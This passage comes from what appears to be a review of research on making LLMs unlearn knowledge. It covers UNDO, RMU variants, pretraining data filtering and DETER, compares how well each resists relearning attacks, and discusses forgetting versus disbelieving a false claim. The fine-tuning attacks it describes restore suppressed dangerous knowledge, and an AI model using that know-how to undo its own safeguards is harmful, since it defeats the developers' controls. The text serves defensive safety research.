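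Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one. Their method, UNDO, shrinks the suppressed model's weights and mixes in random noise N:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Distillation then repairs the damage. The parameter α sets how much of the old weights is lost, from none at 0 to all at 1. Intermediate values trade robustness against computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

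Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks. On Gemma-2-2B and the dangerous-knowledge questions, UNDO again slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between the two. The researchers blame the short repair stage, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. Whether a large developer could do better by spending more on this stage remains untested.

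*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tries to avoid the second training run. It argues that RMU mostly changes the hidden states along their dominant directions, where later fine-tuning easily reverses the change. Its version of RMU removes those directions from the hidden state before computing the loss, so that training changes the minor directions instead.

### Comparison with text the model never saw

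Filtering the pretraining data is the standard for judging these methods, because a model can't retain knowledge it never learned. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that medical knowledge was far harder to restore after token removal than after RMU, and that RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. Removing whole documents was only 1.5 times as robust as RMU, presumably because medical facts also appear in documents about other subjects. During fine-tuning, the loss on medical text fell steeply from the start in models treated with RMU but gradually in filtered models, as one would expect if the filtered models were learning the subject for the first time.

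*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Its strongest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. The version the researchers rate as most resistant to tampering combined this filter with safeguards added after training, so the two approaches can complement each other.

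Two methods change the training run as well as the data. Deleting the reserved part of the network after training, as Shilov and colleagues do, can work as well as filtering. A model that lost its biology knowledge this way withstood 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as a strictly filtered model and 25 more than a model trained with a weaker filter. *DETER* (2026) starts from filtered documents and also suppresses whatever the model still learns about the target subject during pretraining. With medicine as the subject, this more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning at every model size, compared with filtering alone or with RMU, with limited harm to other abilities.

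All of this filtering has to happen before or during pretraining. If a developer discovers a false claim in a finished model, the best-supported option is to distill the model into a fresh or damaged network, which takes considerable compute.

### Forgetting a claim and knowing that it is false

Under Deeb and Roger's definition, a model that has unlearned a fact has no information about it left in its weights. If the fact is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the model can't reject 1949 more reliably than chance. When there are only two possible answers, information that one is false is also information that the other is true. With more than two, a model could identify 450 °F as wrong without being able to identify the right answer, but its weights would still need some information that counts against 450 °F.

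A model that has forgotten the cake claim can still object to 450 °F because it was trained on thousands of ordinary recipes. Forgetting can therefore look like disbelief, even though unlearning doesn't supply the knowledge behind the objection.

Removing a false claim about events after a model's knowledge cutoff leaves the model with nothing to check the claim against. Suppose a model has learned the false report that President Trump abandoned the tariffs of April 2025 before they took effect, and a developer removes it completely. The model then knows nothing about the matter. If a user repeats the report, or later training text contains it, the model has no grounds for doubting it and may learn it again. A model that disbelieved the report could say that the tariffs did take effect, but only if someone had taught it that they did.
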